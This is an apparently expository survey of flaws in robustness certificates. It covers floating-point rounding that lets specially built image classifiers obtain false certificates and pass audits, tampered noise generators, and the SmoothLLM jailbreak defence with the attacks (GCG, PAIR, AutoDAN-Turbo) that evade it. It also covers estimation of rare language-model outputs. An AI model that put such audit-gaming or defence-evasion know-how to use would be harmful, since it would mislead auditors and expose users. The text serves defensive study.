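An assumption that holds by design can still fail in software. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built classifiers that receive false certificates because computers round numbers.

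Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so large numbers lie further apart than small ones. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, noise of around −8 comes in steps of 0.01. Adding it to a pixel value of 8.24 can give 0.10 or 0.11 but never 0.103, whereas adding noise to a pixel value of 0 can give 0.103. The last digits of a noisy value therefore contain information about the original value.

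Voráček and Hein's simplest classifier takes a single number $x$, subtracts a fixed value $a$, and adds it back. It returns class 1 if the result equals $x$ and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would always return 1. But on the three-digit computer with $a = 8.24$, 0.103 becomes −8.14 after the subtraction and 0.10 after the addition, so the classifier returns 0.

They ran this on an ordinary computer with $a = 210/255$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Practically all noisy copies of $a$ were in class 1, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 were. The smoothed classifier therefore changes its answer somewhere between $a$ and 0, a distance of 0.82. The standard procedure nevertheless certified a radius of 1.9 around $a$. (With a simpler and more cautious bound on the share, the radius was 1.26, which is still false.)

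The same trick works on images if the classifier checks every pixel. With $\sigma = 1$, Voráček and Hein could certify a radius of 3.81 around an image, but raising 512 randomly chosen colour values by one level out of 255, a distance of only 0.09, reduced the winning share to 20% or less. They also built a classifier with certificates of radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image had an error within a distance of 1.

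These classifiers contain a list of the images for which they are meant to receive false certificates. Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a robustness audit on a known test set, much as some carmakers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

Voráček and Hein identify three conditions that users of randomized smoothing usually leave unstated:

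- The base classifier's answer does not depend on earlier calls. A program that returns class 0 a million times and class 1 from then on would break this condition.
- The noise samples are independent draws from an exact normal distribution.
- The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap as much as two Gaussian clouds would.

Rounding breaks the second condition, but the false certificates come from the third. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein could find another value at most two levels away where adding noise to the first value had at least a 1% chance of giving a result that the second could never give. This hardly matters for one pixel, but if half of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image are changed in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the changed one is at most $0.99^{1536}$, or about two in ten million.

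In exact arithmetic with $\sigma = 1$, the two clouds would share at least 88% of their probability. On the computer, the chance that even one of 100,000 noisy copies could have come from the other image is about 2%. The votes at one image then give almost no information about the other, unless the base classifier ignores the last digits of its input.

Rounding errors probably have little effect on ordinary networks. Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the certificates of the standard networks they tested. But randomized smoothing is attractive because it needs no assumption about the base classifier, and assuming that rounding errors have little effect on the classifier would add one.

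### A sound version for images

Rounding the noisy image to a coarse scale before running the network would remove most of the leaked information, but not all of it, because some noisy values would fall so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny error could push them across. Voráček and Hein roughly estimate that this would affect 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 14% of noisy ImageNet images. The software that generates Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors.

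Their solution draws the noise directly as a whole number instead of a floating-point number, which works because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The probability of noise $m$, measured in colour levels, is the area under the Gaussian curve between $m - \tfrac12$ and $m + \tfrac12$. The program calculates these areas once, to high precision, and stores them in a table. For each colour value, it draws a random 64-bit whole number, looks up the corresponding noise in the table and adds that noise to the colour value. Adding whole numbers this small causes no rounding error.

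The original theorem still applies, because a network that first rounds its input image is also a base classifier. The only remaining assumption is a fair coin, since 64 tosses produce one random 64-bit number. The random numbers come in very small steps, so a few could fall on the border between two table entries. The chance of this happening anywhere in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is below four in a million, and the program can count any such case as a vote against the certificate.

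The table shows the average time per image, with 100,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| | Standard method | Sound method, same noise for all images | Sound method, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 seconds | 9.87 seconds | 31.70 seconds |
| ImageNet | 8.65 seconds | 8.67 seconds | 129 seconds |

With reused noise, the sound method needs almost no extra computation. Each certificate still has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most ten. But the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise samples could produce many more.

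The sound method didn't change accuracy by more than one percentage point in any of the CIFAR-10 comparisons. For one network with $\sigma = 0.25$, it correctly classified and certified 60.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the standard method. For the single-number classifier with the false certificate, the sound method certified a radius of 0.6, below the distance of 0.82.

Other certificates have rounding problems too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for errors just inside the certified radius of unmodified classifiers. When ordinary software measured the length of the disturbance, they found such errors for more than half of their random linear classifiers and for up to 15% of images on an MNIST network. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain it. Subtracting a small safety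 margin from the radius would be less reliable, because the size of the rounding error depends on the data and the model.

Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. The attack tried many disturbances and judged each by a simple majority vote, so some apparent successes could have been due to chance in the sampling.

### When the generator is faulty

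Computers normally generate random noise with pseudorandom number generators, which calculate a sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. If the sequence has the wrong properties, the robustness certificate can be wrong even without rounding errors.

If a programming mistake halves the standard deviation of the noise, a linear classifier's votes split as they would if the decision boundary were twice as far away, so the certified radius is twice the true distance. Repeated noise can also inflate the radius. If 100 parallel processes start from the same seed and each tests the same 1,000 noisy copies, only 1,000 of the 100,000 recorded votes are independent. Unanimous votes would then support a radius of $2.46\,\sigma$, not the $3.81\,\sigma$ that 100,000 independent votes would support.

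Dahiya and colleagues studied what an adversary could achieve by tampering with the generator. They made small changes to it that left the noise lopsided or altered its tails, and then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images. The most effective change made every noise value positive and inflated the radius by a factor of up to 81. The image with this largest increase must have had an original radius below 0.01, since no radius could exceed 0.80 in this experiment. But among the images that kept the same predicted class, 28% had a radius at least 1.5 times too large.

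Standard checks can miss milder versions of these changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a set of tests for random bits, meant for cryptography. These tests missed the subtlest changes in sequences of 100 bits, the shortest recommended length, and detected them only in sequences longer than about 100,000 bits. Each test of whether the finished noise is normal caught some of the altered generators, but none reliably caught all of them, and a sound generator failed one of the tests.

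Dahiya and colleagues therefore propose separate randomness standards for machine learning. These would test the Gaussian samples as well as the underlying bits, using several tests and around 100,000 samples. Cryptographers mainly need numbers that nobody can predict, while randomized smoothing needs numbers with the correct distribution. A generator can produce unpredictable bits and still give the wrong distribution if the step that turns those bits into Gaussian noise is faulty.

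As with RoMA's confidence scores, passing a test does not prove that a distribution is normal. But here the defender has an advantage, because the noise comes from a program that engineers can inspect or replace. Dahiya and colleagues recommend inspecting it, partly because continuous testing would be too slow. The NIST tests already take hours. Voráček and Hein suggest cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test should be able to distinguish from true randomness. These are slower than the generators common in machine learning. PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses a generator whose designers deliberately weakened a cipher to gain speed.

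### Numerical soundness since 2025

Recent research has moved from errors in the certificate to differences between a network's mathematical definition and its behaviour in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied verifiers that account for rounding but bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic. The output in use depends on details such as the order of additions. In standard double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can evaluate to 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such details and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

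They did not test randomized smoothing, which is less vulnerable in one respect because rounding inside the base classifier does not invalidate the certificate. The theorem allows any base classifier, but the certificate holds only for the one whose predictions were used to compute it. A network that behaves differently on the customer's hardware is a different base classifier and needs a new certificate.

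*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools that check a network's actual code, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

Practice in randomized smoothing seems to have changed little. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) cites Voráček and Hein but states that it does not claim its certificates are sound against floating-point attacks. It also audits the code and proofs of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards low-confidence predictions before counting votes, and points out that the AuditVotes theorem calculates the radius from shares of the remaining votes, while its proof uses shares of all the noisy copies.

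The difference can be large. Suppose 60% of the copies are discarded, 39.9% vote for the leading class and 0.1% for its only rival. Among the remaining votes, the leading class has 99.75%, which would give a radius of $2.81\,\sigma$. But discarding votes selects some of the noise, and the selected noise is no longer Gaussian. Using shares of all the copies, the same proof technique guarantees only

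$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.399) - \Phi^{-1}(0.001)\Big) = 1.42\,\sigma.$$

The original code from Cohen and colleagues does not include the rounding fix either. It was last updated in May 2019, three years before Voráček and Hein's paper, according to a March 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Voráček and Hein added a basic version of the fix to a similar program by changing two lines and adding one class.

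## SmoothLLM and the assumption that altered attacks always fail

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful reply from a language model that would normally refuse the request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing from images to text to block jailbreaks. It takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt and derives a formula for how often the vote succeeds. As with images, the defender generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly. But the formula also depends on an assumption about how the noise affects the attack, which the attacker chooses.

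### A vote over altered prompts

SmoothLLM has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and, in each copy, replace a random share $q$ of the characters with random ones.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to label each reply as harmful or harmless.
4. If more than half of the replies are harmful, return one of them. Otherwise, return a harmless one.

Some attacks append a machine-generated string, the suffix, to a harmful request. The defence relies on the observation that changing a few characters of the suffix usually makes these attacks fail. GCG, a well-known attack of this type, succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama2, two open chat models from 2023. With more than six copies and random replacements, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%.

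The noise also affects harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when SmoothLLM used 20 copies of each prompt and altered 5% of the characters in each copy.

### From changed characters to a certificate

Robey and colleagues call a successful suffix $k$-unstable if

$$\text{the attack fails} \iff \text{at least } k \text{ characters of the suffix have changed}.$$

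Under this definition, only the number of changed characters matters, not which ones they are, so an analyst can calculate the defence's success rate by counting.

Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM alters $M = qm$ random positions. The number $X$ of altered positions that fall in the suffix then has a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn:

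$$\Pr(X = i) = \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i} \bigg/ \binom{m}{M}.$$

A copy is harmless exactly when $X \ge k$, so the probability $\alpha$ that a single copy is harmless is the sum of these terms from $i = k$ upwards. (The full formula also allows for random replacements that happen to match the original character, which has little effect.) The copies are independent, so the number of harmless replies is binomial. A tie counts as a success for the defence, which gives

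$$\Pr(\text{defended}) = \sum_{t \ge N/2} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

(The paper prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs. With 10% of characters altered in the example below, that would make $\alpha$ less than 0.00002. The paper's plots show high probabilities, so they presumably come from the correct formula.)

The average attack on Llama2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. If $k = 6$ and SmoothLLM alters 10% of the characters in each copy, about nine of the 16 altered positions fall in the suffix on average, and $\alpha$ is 0.973. With ten copies, the attack then wins the vote about once in 14 million tries. If SmoothLLM alters 5% instead, $\alpha$ drops to 0.25, and the formula gives the defence a success rate of 8%.

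Randomized smoothing for images estimates how stable an answer is from the votes. SmoothLLM's certificate instead derives $\alpha$ from $k$, which the defender cannot know for an attack nobody has seen before. Robey and colleagues present $k$-instability as a simplifying assumption and use it mainly to guide the choice of $N$ and $q$. Treating the result as a guarantee for a deployed model requires much more confidence in $k$ than that use does.

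### A success rate that does not reach zero

In November 2025, researchers tested this assumption on Llama2 and Vicuna (7B) by changing more and more characters and recording how often the attacks still worked. The success rate fell roughly exponentially, but towards a floor above zero:

$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx a\,e^{-bi} + c.$$

One of the fitted curves has $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$. It gives a success rate of 5.8% after five changes and 4.4% after six. The rate never drops below 1.3%, so no value of $k$ makes the original assumption true for this curve.

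They explain the exponential shape with another independence assumption. If each change has the same independent chance of hitting a character that the attack needs, the chance that all $i$ changes miss shrinks by a constant factor with each additional change. This assumption alone implies that the success rate falls toward zero as $i$ grows, so it does not explain the floor.

The researchers replaced $k$-instability with a weaker condition. An attack is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if it fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters have changed. The bound becomes

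$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(X \ge k),$$

which still counts every copy with fewer than $k$ changes as a success for the attacker. They consider this too pessimistic, so they also offer a version that uses the fitted curve for those copies. Their worked setting is $k = 6$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 10$. The table applies it to the average Llama2 prompt, with the fitted values above.

| Characters altered | Original certificate | $(k,\varepsilon)$ bound | $(k,\varepsilon)$ bound with fitted curve |
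|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 7% | 99.997% |
| 10% | 99.99999% | 99.997% | 99.9997% |

At 10%, the probability of a successful attack under the new condition is about 400 times what the original certificate implies, though still very small. At 5%, nearly all of the certified protection comes from the fitted curve, because most copies have fewer than six changes in the suffix. The researchers also call this version a lower bound, but a curve fitted to average success rates can lie above or below the true rate for a given attack.

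They criticise $k$-instability as too strict to hold in practice. The definition assumes that an attack always succeeds on copies with fewer than $k$ changes and always fails on copies with $k$ or more. The first assumption is conservative, but if some attacks survive $k$ or more changes, the certificate can overstate the protection.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of altered copies, no matter how many characters change. An analyst who assumes $k = 6$ and alters 10% of the characters would still certify that the defense succeeds 99.99999% of the time, but the vote would stop the attack only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, so it helps the attacker whenever $\alpha$ is well below one half.

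### One average for many prompts

The new certificate still assumes that an average over many prompts describes each one. For a single prompt, the votes are independent because SmoothLLM draws fresh noise for every copy. But the binomial formula requires that prompt's own $\alpha$, and the fitted success rates are averages over prompts that may differ greatly.

In a made-up example, each copy has a 0.95 probability of getting a harmless reply for half of the prompts and 0.45 for the other half, an average of 0.70. With 11 copies, putting this average into the formula gives a predicted success rate of 92% for the defence. The actual rate is 68%, because the defence succeeds almost always on the first half of the prompts but only 37% of the time on the rest.

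Adding copies widens the gap. With 101 copies, the formula predicts more than 99.99%, while the true figure falls to about 58%. An attacker who can tell which prompts are harder to defend will use only those, which makes the average a poor measure of the risk.

Averaging can also understate protection. If the two probabilities were 0.05 and 0.55, the formula would predict 8% with 11 copies, but the true figure would be 32%. Averaging overstates protection mainly when the average is high, which is also when a developer is most likely to rely on the certificate.

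The averaged curve would have the same 1.3% floor in two very different cases. If every attack survived in 1.3% of its heavily altered copies, a vote over ten such copies would stop all but about one attack in a billion. If instead 1.3% of attacks survived in every copy, the vote would stop none of those, and the overall success rate would stay at 1.3%.

The curve also gives a success rate of only 31% for unaltered prompts, although the certificate is about attacks that work when unaltered. The curve may fit poorly near zero alterations. But if the average includes attacks that never worked, it makes the working ones look more fragile than they are.

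Some of the residual success rate may come from the jailbreak judge. The researchers report that the rate depends on how the judge handles each model's replies. Robey and colleagues had a similar problem with heavily altered prompts. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several judges counted this as a jailbreak.

A developer can avoid the averaging error by calculating the vote's success rate for each prompt separately and then averaging the rates. A simpler method is to run the complete defence once on each of many test attacks and count the failures. If none of 100 independently chosen attacks succeeds, the failure rate is at most about 3% with 95% confidence. This method needs neither $k$ nor a fitted curve, but its result applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test set.

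The researchers acknowledge that their fitted values are specific to one combination of model, attack and type of alteration, so a developer would have to fit the curve again for each new threat. They also found that the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses ordinary language instead of a garbled suffix, fell more slowly and usually had a higher floor. They suggest a larger $k$ or more copies for such attacks, but more copies help only when a prompt's $\alpha$ is above one half.

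### Attacks in ordinary language

In Robey and colleagues' own tests, SmoothLLM with ten copies and 5% of characters altered reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1% on a newer set of requests, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. On GPT-4, PAIR's rate fell from 50% to 25%.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found that SmoothLLM had even less effect on AutoDAN-Turbo, a more recent attack. It lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to 53% on Qwen2.5 and from 64% to 56% on GPT-3.5.

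Their own defence rewrites each altered copy into normal text before the model reads it, and their analysis does without $k$. They use Hoeffding's inequality to show that the vote succeeds with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, this condition requires an $\alpha$ of 0.89. The exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70, so the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It is also still difficult to apply, because the analyst has to know $\alpha$ for each prompt.

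To find out how much noise is enough, Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the share of text altered, with a slope $L$ that they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum rate of increase. Nothing guarantees such a minimum for an attack whose meaning survives a few typing errors.

More noise may even help some attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of characters altered, on 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources and written in fluent language. Across six open-weight models, the attacks' average success rate was 13.33% without the defence and 15.17% with it.

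| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |

Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise preserves the request's meaning but changes the wording that Phi-4 had learned to refuse. They did not test this explanation. Part of the increase could also come from the vote, since a prompt that gets through on 70% of copies wins a vote of ten copies 85% of the time. The evidence for an increase is moderate. The p-value for Phi-4 is about 0.03, but this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

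These results do not contradict the theorem. If the attack does not use a suffix, or if $k$ is larger than the number of altered characters, the formula gives $\alpha = 0$, so there is no guarantee. The certificate is misleading when an operator measures $k$ on brittle suffixes and applies that value to every prompt.

### Certificates for any attack of limited size

A certificate can avoid assumptions about how fragile the attack is. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) returned to the worst-case reasoning used for images. They certified a detector that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The only limit on the attacker is the number of tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads) that may change.

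In one version, the defence hides each token with probability $\beta$ and averages the detector's verdicts over many such copies. If the attacker changes $d$ tokens, all of them are hidden in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, and those copies contain no trace of the attack. In the worst case, the detector is wrong on all the others. If it flags a share $p$ of the copies of the original harmful prompt, it therefore flags at least

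$$p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of the copies of the changed prompt.

Suppose that $p$ is 0.99 and that the defence blocks a prompt when the detector flags at least half of the copies. Hiding 90% of the tokens then certifies the defence against up to six changed tokens, but hiding 50% certifies it against none, because one changed token could lower the guaranteed share of flagged copies to 0.49. The detector therefore has to recognise harmful requests from a small fraction of their text.

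Chen and colleagues obtained better certificates by replacing tokens with random ones than by hiding them. With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B and an attacker who could change only tokens in a suffix, the average was 6.41. The suffixes in Robey and colleagues' tests averaged 96 characters, which is usually far more than six tokens. Chen and colleagues' method can in principle certify a chat model's replies, not only a detector's output, but they expect useful certificates for replies to remain difficult to obtain without further assumptions about the network.

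## Estimating very rare outputs of language models

Certificates against jailbreaks concern prompts that an attacker chooses, but a language model can also fail on inputs that nobody chose, so rarely that no test set contains an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the task of measuring such failures low probability estimation. Given a network, an input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the output has that property when plain sampling would almost never show it. These failures matter because a deployed model may process far more inputs than its developers test, and a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common.

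Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of the problem. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with one, two and four layers. For any text, such a network computes a logit for each of 48,262 possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the input. For a target token $t$ and an input distribution $D$, the quantity to estimate is

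$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(t \text{ has the highest logit on input } x\big).$$

The eight input distributions include hexadecimal strings, Python code, and English and Spanish words. Each input has 21 to 34 tokens, and a program draws each token independently. The inputs are therefore independent by design, like the noise in randomized smoothing, but the resulting text is unlike anything a person would write. One English example contains the words "is invent School not found from".

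To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each network on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the network about 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

### Searching for inputs that produce the token

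Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, under which the target token comes first more often, and corrects for the change with weights:

$$p = E_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}(t \text{ comes first})\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the token comes first and 0 otherwise. Suppose a token comes first on one input in ten million, and $Q$ makes all of those inputs 10,000 times more likely. The token then comes first about once in 1,000 runs, and each occurrence is weighted by 1/10,000. The estimate is still one in ten million, but it takes thousands of runs instead of tens of millions.

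Wu and Hilton built two versions of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target logit at each position and makes those tokens more likely. It still draws each position independently, so it can miss combinations of tokens, such as when the target logit is high only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. Its method of proposing changes is adapted from GCG, the jailbreak attack that SmoothLLM defends against.

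Both versions must find inputs that produce the token. If they find none, the estimate is zero. If two equally common kinds of input produce the token and the search finds only one, the estimate will usually be half the true value. The formula is still correct on average, because a run that happens to find the other kind gives it a very large weight. But such runs may be too rare to occur in practice.

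### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) does not have to find any input that produces the token. It has five steps:

1. Run the network on $n = 65{,}536$ random inputs and record the 512 activations from which the network computes its logits.
2. Whiten these activations, which means shifting and linearly transforming them so that all 512 coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with each other.
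3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would put the target token first, and call its direction $d$.
4. Split each whitened activation into a part $a_i$ along $d$ and a remainder $b_i$.
5. Combine every $a_i$ with every $b_j$, and report the share of these $n^2$ combinations that put the target token first.

The last step turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to detect a probability of one in a billion. How much this helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. If both are normally distributed and contribute equally, detecting a one-in-a-billion event takes about 32,000 samples. If one contributes twice as much as the other, it takes about 100,000. If $a$ alone determines the outcome, it takes a billion, because recombining adds no new values of $a$.

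Whitening guarantees that $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, but Step 5 requires them to be independent, since it treats every remainder as equally likely to occur with every $a_i$. If the activations were jointly Gaussian, being uncorrelated would imply independence. But language model activations have heavy tails, with a few extreme outliers, and these can remain after whitening.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ be single numbers that are zero on most inputs. On one input in 10,000, $a$ is $+100$ or $-100$ with equal probability, and the same is true of $b$. Both have variance 1. Suppose the target token comes first exactly when both are $+100$. If the outliers in $a$ and $b$ never occur on the same input, the true probability is zero. If they always occur together, but with independent signs, it is one in 40,000. In both cases $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, and with enough samples QLD gives the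 same estimate of $0.00005^2$, or one in 400 million.

### The 2024 comparison

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

This loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so a tenfold overestimate gives the same loss for a common token as for a rare one. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate $\hat p$ with $a\hat p^c + b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss. To score each token, they used values fitted to the other tokens.

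The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three networks. Like RoMA, Gaussian Logit Difference relies on a normal distribution, which it uses to model the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. Even with parameters fitted to the true probabilities, it was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

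QLD improved with more samples, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. More samples would have removed any error from an uneven split between $a$ and $b$, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

They still think methods like QLD are worth developing, because some rare outputs are practically impossible to find by searching. If a network computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random would give an accurate estimate of that hash's probability. A developer could also train a network to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the failures found, whereas using QLD could in principle lower the probability of failures that nobody has found.

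### Reaching the rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison after fixing a bug in the public code for QLD. They found that QLD's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and attributed this to heavy-tailed activations that are uncorrelated but not independent. As the outlier example shows, such dependence can bias QLD in either direction, so QLD need not overestimate in other networks.

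Their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), also works with whitened activations but does not recombine them. It uses multi-level splitting, as Webb and colleagues did for image networks. Let $s$ be the target logit minus the highest other logit, so that the token comes first when $s \ge 0$. For rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \cdots < L_K = 0$,

$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\,\Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \cdots \Pr(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

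The algorithm starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs and sets the first level so that about 40% of them score above it. It replaces the rest with copies of those that did, then tries to move each point 900 times by a small random step, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. It then sets the next level from the new scores, which is why the method is called adaptive. Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so it takes about 23 rounds to reach one in a billion.

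### Costs of over- and underestimation

Parulekar and Liu also wanted to score raw estimates, including zeros, without first adjusting them to known probabilities. They proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which is based on

$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt.$$

Multiplying the loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$ gives rare and common tokens similar weight. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. Without $\varepsilon$, the loss at $\alpha = 2$ is the Itakura–Saito loss, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally when they are off by the same factor.

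Another common measure, the squared relative error $(\hat p/p - 1)^2$, has the opposite tendency. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this error is at most 1 for any underestimate, so a method whose estimates are far too low can look accurate. The table compares the penalties, leaving out $\varepsilon$.

| Estimate | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ | Squared relative error |
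|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 81 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 998,001 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 0.998 |

Parulekar and Liu's results depend strongly on this choice. The next table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions.

| Method | 1 layer, $\alpha=1.5$ | 2 layers, $\alpha=1.5$ | 4 layers, $\alpha=1.5$ | 1 layer, $\alpha=2$ | 2 layers, $\alpha=2$ | 4 layers, $\alpha=2$ |
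|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

With equal penalties, GA-AMLS does better than QLD on the one- and four-layer networks and about equally well on the two-layer one. The two-layer result is close only because of the hexadecimal strings, without which the averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. GA-AMLS's advantage is limited to rarer tokens. For tokens more common than about one in two million, QLD does better on the two- and four-layer networks.

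At $\alpha = 2$ the ranking reverses. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but errs in both directions, and one estimate that is 1,000 times too low adds as much to the loss as 168 estimates that are 1,000 times too high. QLD mostly overestimates, which adds less to the loss. A safety auditor who fears missing a catastrophic failure may prefer that bias, but GA-AMLS would better serve a developer deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first.

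Importance sampling falls from first place in 2024 to last because it often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's fitted formula replaced those zeros with a reasonable value, but fitting it requires the true probabilities, which an analyst would not have in practice. The size of the new penalty for a zero is also partly arbitrary. With the $\varepsilon$ used at $\alpha = 2$, it is about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion token and about 30 million for a one-in-100,000 token. An analyst can also see when a search has returned zero and treat it as failed, but would have no such warning that an estimate was 1,000 times too low.

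The averages are poor in absolute terms too. A guess of one in ten million for every token, made without running any network, would be off by a factor of at most 100. This guess relies on knowing the range from which Wu and Hilton selected the tokens. At $\alpha = 1.5$, its loss is at most 16.2 per token, which is lower than any average in the table. At $\alpha = 2$, the $3/N$ bound for a token that never comes first in 65,536 runs has a loss of at most 9.7, and only QLD on the one-layer network has a lower average. A few enormous errors probably account for much of these averages, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a typical estimate is.

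### A fitted distribution of activations

GA-AMLS must account for which activations are plausible when it moves its points. Parulekar and Liu model each whitened coordinate as a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and treat the 512 coordinates as independent. They acknowledge that the method still makes an independence assumption, though an explicit one that an analyst can replace.

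The algorithm estimates how often the token would come first if activations followed the fitted distribution. The estimate will be too low if the fitted tails are too thin in the direction that produces the token, and too high if they are too heavy. Running the algorithm longer does not correct this error.

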